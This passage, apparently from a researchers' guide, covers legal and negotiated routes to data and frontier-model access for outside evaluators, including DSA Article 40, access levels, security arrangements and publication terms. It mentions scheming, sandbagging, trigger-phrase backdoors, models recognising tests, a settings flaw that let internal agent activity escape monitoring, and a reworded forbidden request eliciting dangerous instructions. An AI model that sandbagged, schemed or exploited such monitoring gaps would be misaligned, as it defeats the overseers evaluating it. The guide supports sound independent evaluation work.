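The Commission has been more active on public data. It fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, in its first formal finding that a company had breached the DSA. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* treats the decision as a guide to how the Commission interprets Article 40. AliExpress avoided a fine by making binding commitments, including some on researchers' access. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

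These cases make the right more credible, but they don't give an individual researcher a quick remedy. The Commission looks for a pattern of violations and won't rule on single complaints. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that EU case law hasn't settled whether researchers can sue a platform themselves for breaking the DSA. Companies can also contest their designation. Amazon and Zalando both lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed.

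### Recommender systems and AI features

The law covers much of the AI inside designated services. The regulation gives examples of data that researchers can request, including what individual users saw, the information used to personalize their recommendations, and the results of tests the company ran before launching a feature. Companies must also supply documents needed to understand the data, such as change logs. If these rules had applied in 2020, outsiders might have learned about the emergency changes to Facebook's feed from Meta's records instead of working out their effect afterwards.

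But this right covers only data, so researchers can't use it to make a company run a new experiment. A request for the results of a test the company never ran would presumably fail, because the company can object that the data don't exist. It is less clear whether a model's weights could count as data. A company would almost certainly call them trade secrets, and the regulator would then have to decide whether a secure environment would protect them well enough.

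AI features that a company adds to a designated service are covered too. AlgorithmWatch used one of the first requests under the new rules to ask about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. It wants to know how many people still visit other websites after a search and how many just read the summary. Outsiders can copy the summaries but can't see what people do next, so paragraph 4 is best suited to questions like this. MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA* reported that Google gave the Commission a risk assessment of the feature before launching it in the EU, so Google should also have relevant documents.

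### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*), and it was still the only one in mid-October. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so in December 2026 researchers can't yet use Article 40 to get data about ChatGPT.

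It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission counted the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that OpenAI may also have to assess the risks of the chat function, because the law covers systems related to the search engine. That reading is reasonable, but the paper acknowledges that the question is open.

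Suppose the hypothetical housing study moved to Berlin and compared answers in German, Turkish and Arabic. The American version would fail the purpose requirement because the risk has to be in the EU, but the Berlin version could fit under discrimination or consumer protection. The team could ask OpenAI how many conversations about eviction led to a web search in each language. OpenAI might reply that it doesn't sort conversations by topic and has no such data. A safer request would name 50 housing advice websites and ask how often ChatGPT cited each one, by language and month. OpenAI could probably count that from its logs without showing the researchers any conversations, which would also make the security condition easier to meet.

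Public data will probably be less useful here than on social media. ChatGPT normally shows an answer only to the person who asked, so there may be little that counts as publicly accessible.

Researchers still can't use these rules to request data on most frontier models. Selling a model to other businesses through an API doesn't make a developer the operator of a platform or search engine, however capable the model is. A chatbot with 10 million users in the EU is also too small to be designated, however dangerous its model is.

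### No equivalent in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap. It gives the Commission the power to examine general-purpose models, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. An academic might get access as one of these experts, for instance as a member of the Act's scientific panel, but can't apply for access to pursue their own research question.

The voluntary code of practice comes closer, because companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, so that the evaluators can help watch for serious risks after release. But each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators. If a company turns down a university, no regulator can order access on the university's behalf, as one could under Article 40.

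### When an application is worth the trouble

Under Article 40, a platform can't choose the researchers, withhold data because a study might embarrass it, or add data-handling conditions that the regulator didn't approve. A legal process that took eight months or a year would be an improvement if researchers got the data at the end, because voluntary access could be even slower, as Social Science One found.

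Universities bear most of the costs and receive no funding for them, which will be harder for poorer universities. Weller's list of requirements includes international security standards and a data protection assessment, both of which need specialist staff. Larger projects take more work, because comparing three platforms requires three applications. A new application is also needed if a doctoral student joins after approval or a team wants to keep its access beyond the agreed date.

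Requesting data is worth the effort when the question is how people in Europe use a service and only the company has the records, but not when researchers can answer the question by prompting the model. AlgorithmWatch's question about clicks requires company records, while the quality of ChatGPT's housing advice can mostly be studied with prompts. A team could start prompting and submit its application at the same time, but it shouldn't let a doctorate depend on the outcome of the application. It could also use the early results to make a stronger case that the data is necessary, for example by showing that ChatGPT cites worse sources in Turkish and that only OpenAI knows how many people have seen them.

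## Negotiating deeper access with a developer

European law doesn't entitle academics to examine a frontier model's internals or to test a model before its release. A university team that needs either must negotiate with the developer. A developer can refuse a vague request for "full access" more easily than a request for three specific things the team needs to answer its research question.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) is a good example to follow. Apollo wants to know whether AI models ever try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them. The paper divides this question into four claims that a developer should be able to make. One is that no model attempted subversion while the company was using it internally. Checking this requires logs of internal use, because tests of a finished model can't show what an earlier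 version did. Another is that training didn't reward subversion. Checking this requires training records and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training).

### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things an outside tester needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below. The table lists the main contents of each level.

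| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and answers before release, raw chain of thought, checkpoints, a version without safety training, filters that the tester can switch off | Fine-tuning (further training on the tester's examples), the probability of each word the model might write | The values computed inside the network, custom training objectives, the filters themselves |
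| Information | Hidden instructions, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, brief statements about internal tests | Settings used when the model runs, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues call AL1 black-box access, but it includes much more than that term usually means. A university with a paid account doesn't have AL1 access, because it can't test models before release, see the raw chain of thought or switch off the filters.

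The levels are an interpretation of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today without serious security risks. A company doesn't have to offer the same level in every row, and more access of one kind can partly make up for less of another. For example, if a model would answer "yes" to a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, a team that asks 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer. If the interface also returns probabilities, the team can read the 0.001 from a single query. This saves time but works best for one-word answers, because a longer answer can be worded in many ways.

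### An example: refusal or inability

Suppose a university biology team asks an unreleased model 200 questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, and the model gives useful answers to 60. It rarely refuses outright, but many of its answers are vague. Either the model lacks the biological knowledge, or its safety training suppresses better answers. If the cause is safety training, someone might find a way around it, and the model would then be more dangerous than its score suggests.

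The team first reads the raw chain of thought. If the model works out the right diagnosis and then leaves it out of the answer, it is clearly holding back. If the diagnosis never appears, both explanations remain possible.

Next, the team asks a version without safety training the same questions. If that version gives 150 useful answers, the original model already had the knowledge. If it also gives 60, the model more likely lacks the knowledge, but the developer may not have removed the safety training completely, or the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

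The team then fine-tunes a copy of the model on 50 of the questions, with good answers supplied, and tests it on the other 150. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 45 of those 150 usefully. If it now answers 110, the training probably brought out knowledge the model already had, because 50 examples are too few to teach so much biology. To check that the training didn't just teach the expected style of answer, the team can give the same training to a downloaded model known to be weak at biology. If that model's score hardly changes, learning the style doesn't explain the first model's improvement.

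The team should ask for the raw chain of thought, a version of the model without safety training, and fine-tuning access on the developer's servers. It doesn't need the weights or the training data, and can say so in its request.

### Whether black-box access is enough

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarizes the argument. Testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions shape which ones they try. They may also misidentify what caused an answer, because they don't know how the developer designed the model.

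Backdoors illustrate the first problem. A backdoor is hidden behavior that a particular phrase triggers. If the phrase is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible phrases, and a million queries would test one in a million of them. A tester who can look inside the network may find signs of the backdoor without guessing the phrase.

Apollo Research adds that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. Prompting the final version does little to address those risks, or the problem of models that recognize when they are being tested.

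Most of the evidence for white-box access comes from models anyone can download, which weakens the case for it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. Under an agreement made in November, Goodfire's researchers will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models, which should provide some evidence. For now, it is reasonable to believe that black-box testing misses important things, but it is less certain how many of them white-box testing would catch in the largest models.

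### The security argument

Developers worry that an outsider could steal a model, leak its design or tamper with it. The nearest thing to a precedent came in February 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers copies of the weights of its LLaMA model. The weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them.

Hurel and colleagues work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. They held three workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists, then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. Part of their matrix appears below.

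| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Use after approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |

Changing a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, is the riskiest kind of access overall, but the danger is greatest when customers use the altered model. The biology team's request avoids most of the risk of tampering if the team fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer then deletes that copy.

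The high rating for bypassing safeguards with ordinary prompts is also a poor reason to turn evaluators away. The decision should depend on how much risk an evaluator adds, and every customer can already send such prompts.

Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative. The ratings rest largely on expert judgment, some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the supporting examples didn't involve evaluators. Google supported the project, which might have made the researchers sympathetic to developers' fears, but they conclude that companies should match protections to particular risks instead of restricting access uniformly.

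### Ways to limit the risk

A research interface lets evaluators use some of the deeper tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The biology team could upload its 50 examples, start the fine-tuning and question the resulting model. The interface still needs limits, because researchers have worked out part of a commercial model's design from the probabilities it returned.

More sensitive material may require a secure room. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes such arrangements in other fields. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts examine source code on a secured computer at a law firm, which logs each visit and lets nobody take copies away.

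Evaluators can also work on the developer's machines under supervision. The developer records what the evaluators open and checks any notes or results before they take them out of the building, much as health data centers do with researchers' tables. Hurel and colleagues recommend login credentials that expire automatically, security training, and an assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins.

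These measures protect the developer, but they also let it see what the evaluator is looking for. A team testing whether a company's monitoring works might not want the monitoring staff to know which cases it will try. The agreement could restrict the activity logs to security staff who are not involved in the work being assessed.

### Routes open to academics

| Route | Who can use it | What it usually provides | Main limit | How access ends |
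|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher access program | Applicants the company approves | Credits or fewer restrictions on a model | Little or no access to internals | Credits expire or the company closes the account |
| Invited expert testing | People the company selects | An unreleased model | The company's timetable and confidentiality terms | The testing period finishes |
| Joint project | Partners the company accepts | Whatever the project needs, possibly including staff | The company helps choose the question | The project finishes or either side leaves |
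| Open-weight model | Anyone with the hardware who accepts the license | The weights, and freedom to retrain a copy | It may behave differently from the closed model | The developer can't take back a downloaded copy |

Access programs can be narrow. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to give approved cybersecurity researchers more permissive models. Hurel and colleagues note that the program doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation, so the biology team would need a different route. Before applying to any program, a team should find out whether approval would change what it may ask the model or only get its queries paid for. It should also ask how much notice the company gives before ending access, and whether the company has to give a reason.

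Joint projects can provide the deepest access and are a common way for a company to get to know an evaluator. In October 2025, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published a study of data poisoning jointly with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. But a study co-written with a developer is hard to present as an independent check on that developer.

An open-weight model is often the best place to start. The biology team could try its whole procedure on one, including the fine-tuning, without asking anyone. The results would show whether the method works, though they wouldn't establish what the closed model can do. A developer has less reason to refuse a method that other people have already tested.

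### How much time testers have had

The EU code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no developer that gave outside testers longer than that, and some had given far less. The 2025 figures below come from Anthropic's system cards.

| Date | Testers | Developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | A week or less for each model |
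| March 2026 | METR, one person | Anthropic | Three weeks |
| July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI | Six days on site |
| Agreed November 2026 | Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks |
| Agreed November 2026 | Apollo Research, six people | OpenAI | Four months |

The 2025 testers examined models shortly before release, while the 2026 teams worked inside the companies on broader questions, so the table doesn't show that pre-release testing has become longer. Total effort also depends on the number of people. If all six Apollo staff work full time, their four months will come to about 100 person-weeks, compared with three for METR's work in March.

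With less than three weeks, testers usually have time only to run existing tests and look for obvious weaknesses, not to write new tests or repeat those that went wrong. A university would also need time for ethics approval and a contract, so it should have both in place and its tests written before a developer offers access.

More time wouldn't have solved every problem METR and Redwood faced at OpenAI while investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

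### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, on September 18, six days after promising to embed evaluators. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see.

In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the METR team had six people, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and in early talks with Hugging Face, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

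METR published its first results on November 5. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of the company's August risk report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

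OpenAI's agreements, which it linked to the White House Accord, are more limited. OpenAI decides what each evaluator sees based on what the assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped" access for studying whether models try to subvert their developer. In the first phase of its assessment, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful outputs. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the assessment doesn't cover other runs.

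Limiting access to what the research question requires is sensible for a well-defined test, but it works less well when nobody knows where the problem is. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting caused the company's software to mislabel the activity of internal AI agents, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. A narrower list of permitted files might have kept METR from finding it. A university should ask for the clause that Charnock and colleagues recommend, which lets embedded evaluators request anything else they need and requires the developer to give a specific reason for each refusal.

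### What a university team would need

The developers mostly chose organizations they already knew. Over the previous year, METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and Apollo had worked with OpenAI on preventing and detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. These groups also have staff who can leave other work for months. Few organizations are qualified, so developers had a practical reason to start with these groups, but going first gives them an advantage in later rounds.

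A university would have to release several people full time. Postdocs and research engineers are the most realistic choice, since professors teach and doctoral students need to publish. Everyone would probably need background checks and would work on the developer's machines. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor of the developer. Some American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined. A similar rule could limit where a postdoc on a short contract can work next, so the university should agree to extend the contract or send permanent staff.

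The team would also have to meet the developer's own conditions. Anthropic looks for expertise in how evaluations can go wrong, which a laboratory could demonstrate by publishing its method and results on open-weight models. It also looks for independence, which rules out holding shares in the company, so a university's endowment could again be a problem.

A university may find it easier to join a specialist evaluator's team than to lead one. Apollo, for example, knows how to look for scheming but may not have anyone who can judge a model's medical advice in Vietnamese. The university could lend it a clinician for six weeks without taking on the contract, provided the developer approved the extra person.

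Academics have already tried to influence the terms of access. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including professors at Berkeley, Princeton, Stanford and MIT. The letter asks each developer to embed several organizations with different expertise and give them the same access as its highly privileged employees. It also says that embedding should not replace wider access for independent researchers. Wider access would help far more academics, because few could ever work inside a company.

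### Developers still choose their examiners

The letter says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture may not meet this condition, because it advises companies on using AI, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. An evaluator investing that much alongside a developer has a strong reason to maintain the relationship.

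Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI picked four good partners but that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Apollo Research, one of the four, had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

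An evaluator can still disagree with the developer that chose it, as METR did over the warning threshold. But METR also found the overall risk to be low, so the disagreement did little to test the relationship. Agreeing in advance on continuous access, and letting evaluators decide when to inspect, would make it harder for a developer to punish an unwelcome finding by withholding the next invitation. The developer would still choose which evaluators to invite. Illinois's audit requirement, which takes effect in 2028, won't change that, because each developer will hire its own auditor.

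## Agreeing what may be published after confidential testing

A university that tests an unreleased model must agree with the developer on what it may publish. Academics need to publish, and a doctoral student has to put the results in a thesis that examiners can read. But the developer is showing them a product it hasn't announced, perhaps along with technical details that its competitors would like to see. Some findings are also dangerous to publish, such as the wording of a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin.

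Developers have good reasons to want to read a draft before it is published. Anthropic points out that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. OpenAI also checks drafts for factual errors, which outsiders can easily make after a few weeks with an unfamiliar system. If testers refused all confidentiality, developers would probably show them much less. But developers who are allowed to check a draft for secrets can end up with the power to approve its conclusions too.

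### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside organizations that test models before release. The excerpts use different names for the same parties, so they probably come from more than one contract.

One excerpt makes three things confidential: what the tester learns about OpenAI, the tester's own "work product" and the terms of the agreement. An academic might not expect work product to be included, and it could cover the team's own results. The tester may use confidential information only for its work for OpenAI, so if the test questions count as work product, the team would need permission to use them on another company's model. The excerpt exempts information that the tester already had, which is a good reason to write the questions before signing and keep dated copies. Confidential terms are also awkward,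 because readers need to know what conditions the team accepted.

Ownership of the tester's work varies by contract. Under the contract excerpt on publication, either the tester "retains" the right to use its work or OpenAI "licenses back" that right, which implies that OpenAI sometimes owns the work. In both cases, the tester may use the work for research, teaching and academic publication, but not commercially.

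The same excerpt requires the tester to submit any publication or disclosure to OpenAI for written approval. It sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. "Disclosure" could include giving a conference talk or sending a thesis to an outside examiner.

Outputs of unreleased models are confidential, and so is anything the tester creates or discovers by using those models. A model counts as unreleased if the particular version, down to the individual snapshot (a saved copy of the model), is not public on the date the tester proposes to publish. A result that is confidential in May could therefore stop being confidential in June if that snapshot is released, though the tester would still need approval to publish it.

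The terms in the last excerpt are more generous. Most information stops being confidential two years after disclosure, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. A researcher may also publish results from a generally available version in a noncommercial academic paper without asking permission. A university that can't change much else should at least ask for these terms.

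### A flaw in a version that never comes out

Suppose a doctoral student tests three snapshots of an unreleased model in March 2027. The second gives tenants the wrong deadline for responding to an eviction notice in 30% of its Vietnamese answers, compared with 4% of its English ones. The student reports this, and the developer retrains the model. In May the developer releases the third snapshot, which gets the deadlines right. It never releases the second, and the student's thesis is due in June 2028.

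Under the excerpt on publication, the finding is confidential because it came from a snapshot that isn't public, and releasing a later snapshot doesn't change that. The student needs written permission to publish, and the developer could refuse or not answer. If the contract has the two-year limit, the student could publish in March 2029, nine months after the thesis is due, unless the developer claimed the result as a trade secret.

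Under the more generous terms, the student could publish the results for the third snapshot without permission. But those results alone would give the impression that nothing had ever been wrong. Other developers could learn more from knowing that the flaw appeared during training and that retraining removed it. Until the student has written permission, the thesis should include enough work on downloadable models to pass without the confidential results.

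### Why many universities refuse a veto

Many research universities won't sign a contract that lets a sponsor block publication. They don't want a student's degree to depend on a company's permission, and they don't want a sponsor to publish only the favorable studies, which would mislead readers even if each study was accurate. They usually accept a short delay, often 30 to 60 days, so that the sponsor can check for its own confidential information or apply for a patent.

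American universities also have a legal reason. US export law restricts sending certain technology abroad, and it counts sharing that technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export. Many American laboratories rely on foreign students, so they depend heavily on the law's exclusion for fundamental research.

The exclusion is in section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations. That section defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons." The exclusion applies to results that are "intended to be published," which generally means the researchers are free to publish them without restriction.

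The rule does allow a sponsor to review a draft solely to make sure that it doesn't inadvertently reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. The sponsor may also check for threats to patent rights if this delays publication only temporarily. OpenAI's 2025 terms go further. They can make the tester's own results confidential, and they allow review for accuracy as well as secrecy. A university that signed them would probably lose the exclusion for that project, at least while the restrictions lasted.

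That wouldn't make the project illegal, or even mean it needed an export license, because the law doesn't control most technology tightly. But the university would have to check what the project produced and who could see it. The exclusion also doesn't cover technology the developer hands over for the research, so confidential technical files need checking even if the team is free to publish everything it finds.

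### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026, both leading developers promised outside evaluators more freedom than the 2025 excerpts allowed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and that OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

The evaluators' open letter of September 18, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, was more specific. Evaluators would have full editorial control, and a company could have material redacted only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Of these grounds, intellectual property is the weak point, because a company can apply the term to almost anything it knows about its models. The letter also called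 for narrower confidentiality agreements, direct communication with the company's board, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. Evaluators would be free to report where they disagreed with one another or with the company's staff.

On October 13 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both companies had wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

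The companies were also discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators at work and whether to ban evaluators from working inside two developers at once. The ban would address the fear of leaks better than control over the report, since someone who wants to pass secrets to a competitor doesn't need to publish them.

The account relies on anonymous sources, but the companies' replies partly support it. Anthropic told Reuters that returning evaluators decided their own methods, findings and publications. It kept a right to review and approve reports by new organizations while they learned how its models worked. Almost any university would count as new, so this exception matters more to academics than the general promise does.

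OpenAI replied that it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. A year earlier it had written that it reviewed and approved publications, so it had softened either its position or just its wording.

### The terms the evaluators signed

The agreements OpenAI signed in November gave evaluators more freedom than its earlier contracts, but less than the letter called for. The table compares the 2025 excerpts and the letter with the terms Transluce published.

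| | OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | Evaluators' letter | Transluce's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the text | OpenAI's written approval, with an exception in one excerpt | Evaluator | Transluce |
| What the company can seek to remove | No stated limit where approval applies | Material on a short list, for a limited time | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Results from unreleased models | Confidential | No general ban | No publication of results on internal-only models |
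| Describing the terms | Terms are confidential | Evaluator can describe them | Transluce can describe them |

Transluce can take disagreements about redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete report, so people with authority over the company will see what the public can't. However, the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

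Under Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for providing these confirmations. Requiring confirmation could stop an employee's mistaken remark from becoming a finding, but it also gives OpenAI influence over evidence about its own practices that may not exist in any document.

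Evaluators have published unwelcome conclusions about developers that gave them confidential material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

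Readers can't easily tell how much a company's comments change a report. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes OpenAI's review of the report that METR and Redwood Research published in August on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after its comments. They said that, apart from exclusions they identified, they had omitted nothing else relevant to their conclusions. The comments may well have improved the report, but readers can't judge this without the earlier draft.

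### Ways to limit a developer's review

The most important safeguard is to limit the developer's review to confidential facts that it supplied. This protects its secrets without giving it control over the team's results. But it doesn't settle every dispute. A Reuters source who knew about past dealings with the companies said that what they consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk.

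If the developer has 30 days to object and silence counts as consent, a busy legal department can't delay a thesis by failing to reply. But the developer could still object to everything on the last day, so the contract also needs an arbiter whom both sides trust and who can read the disputed passages in confidence. The two sides should choose the arbiter before testing starts, because they will find it much harder to agree once they are arguing about a result.

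An embargo on findings until a model's release protects a legitimate but short-lived interest in keeping the launch a surprise. The embargo also needs a fixed end date, because otherwise findings about a version that is never released could never be published.

A sealed annex lets the team give evidence to a regulator or another public body without publishing it. This works well for dangerous details, but it is a poor substitute for publishing ordinary findings, because other researchers can't check the evidence and the public has to trust the recipient to act.

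A university should insist on the right to describe its team's access and limits, which is the right that burdens the developer least. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. METR (2025) did this in its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks. It listed the unredacted documents it had seen, including an internal review by one of Anthropic's teams. It also said it had asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions behind the review but couldn't publish the answers. Readers couldn't examine the evidence, but they knew which parts of the argument they had to take on trust.

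*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an agreement should protect the evaluator's private material as well as the developer's. Without that protection, a developer could, for example, train on the evaluator's private test questions. The paper considers cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both sides. A contract can provide simpler protection, and OpenAI has already agreed not to retain some testers' data.

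### A model clause

The following draft combines these safeguards. A university's lawyers would need to adapt it.

1. The university owns its questions, methods and results, and decides what to publish.

2. The developer will mark confidential information when it supplies it. The university's test results are not confidential information, even if the developer never releases the version tested.

3. The university will send the developer each draft 30 days before submitting it. The developer may point out errors, which the university will consider. It may require a cut only where a passage contains marked information, personal data, or details that would materially help someone cause serious harm. It must identify the passage and give a reason. If it doesn't reply within 30 days, the university may publish.

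4. The university will not publish results from an unreleased version until the developer releases that version or a successor, or until six months after testing ends, whichever comes first.

5. Dangerous details will go into a sealed annex for the developer and a named public body. The paper will still state what the university found and how serious it is.

6. If the university disputes a cut, the arbiter will decide within 14 days whether point 3 allows it.

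7. The university may publish this agreement, describe the access it requested and received, and explain how any cut affected its conclusions.

8. A student may submit a thesis on time, and the examiners may read the full version in confidence.

9. The developer will not train on the university's questions, or keep them after testing ends.

An American university should show points 4 and 5 to its export control office. The embargo restricts publication, so the fundamental research exclusion might not apply until the embargo ends, and it might never apply to details that stay in the sealed annex.

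### An embarrassing finding and a dangerous one

The eviction finding is merely embarrassing. The embargo ends when the developer releases the third snapshot in May 2027, and the student sends the developer a draft on June 1. On June 30 the developer asks the student to remove the 30% figure because it could damage sales. That isn't a permitted ground, so the arbiter rejects the request by mid-July. The student can submit the paper almost a year before the thesis is due.

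The result would be less satisfactory if the developer had told the student in confidence that Vietnamese made up only 0.1% of the training text. That figure could help explain the flaw, but the developer could have it cut because it was marked confidential. The student would then have to report the flaw without this explanation and say that the developer removed information about a possible cause.

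Suppose a biology team rewords a forbidden request and gets usable instructions from an unreleased model in 12 of 40 attempts. The team should tell the developer that day instead of waiting to finish a draft. The wording and the answers go into the annex. The developer also wants to leave the success rate out of the published paper, arguing that it would encourage attackers to look for the wording.

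If the developer has fixed the flaw, the success rate gives attackers little help and should stay in the paper. The draft clause doesn't cover a developer that releases the model before fixing the flaw, which would end the embargo while people were still at risk. It needs another sentence allowing the arbiter to delay publication of a dangerous finding for up to 90 days, with one extension, while the developer works on a fix. Even then, other researchers couldn't repeat the test from the paper alone, so the public body would have to repeat it or let another approved team see the annex.

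No contract clause can stop researchers from softening their own paper. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the standard Transluce will use to document its working conditions, can't prevent the hope of future access from influencing an evaluation. He also points out that the standard's check on employment ties misses pending job offers. A university could reduce the temptation by keeping the draft it first sent to the developer and publishing a list of the substantive changes made afterwards, with the reason for each.

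The developer may reject the clause, since it can usually find another evaluator. If it does, the university could give up some control over results from unreleased versions, but it should keep points 7 and 8 and the right to publish results from released versions without approval. OpenAI has accepted that last term in at least one agreement. If the developer won't accept these terms, the university would do better to wait and test the public version as an ordinary customer.

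## Working with government AI institutes

A university that can't agree terms with a developer may still contribute to tests of unreleased models by working with a government institute that already has access. The university can join a consortium, win a grant, write tests under contract or lend the institute a member of staff. Institutes publish much less about contracts and secondments than about consortia and grants, so the last two rows of the table describe the terms a university should expect for confidential government work, not those of a particular agreement.

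| Route | What the academic receives | What the academic gives up | What the academic may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | A say in draft standards, and contact with developers and other testers | Unpaid time, and freedom to comment on the consortium | Research as the agreement allows, but only approved wording about the consortium |
| Grant | Money, and sometimes computing and an adviser | Some choice of topic, and time spent on reports | Usually the findings, subject to the grant agreement |
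| Contract | Payment, and a test that the institute may run on unreleased models | Choice of question, and often control of the test | Probably the method, but not secret questions or confidential results |
| Secondment | The institute's tools and colleagues, and possibly unreleased models | Time for other research, and freedom to discuss the work | What the institute clears |

### The NIST consortium

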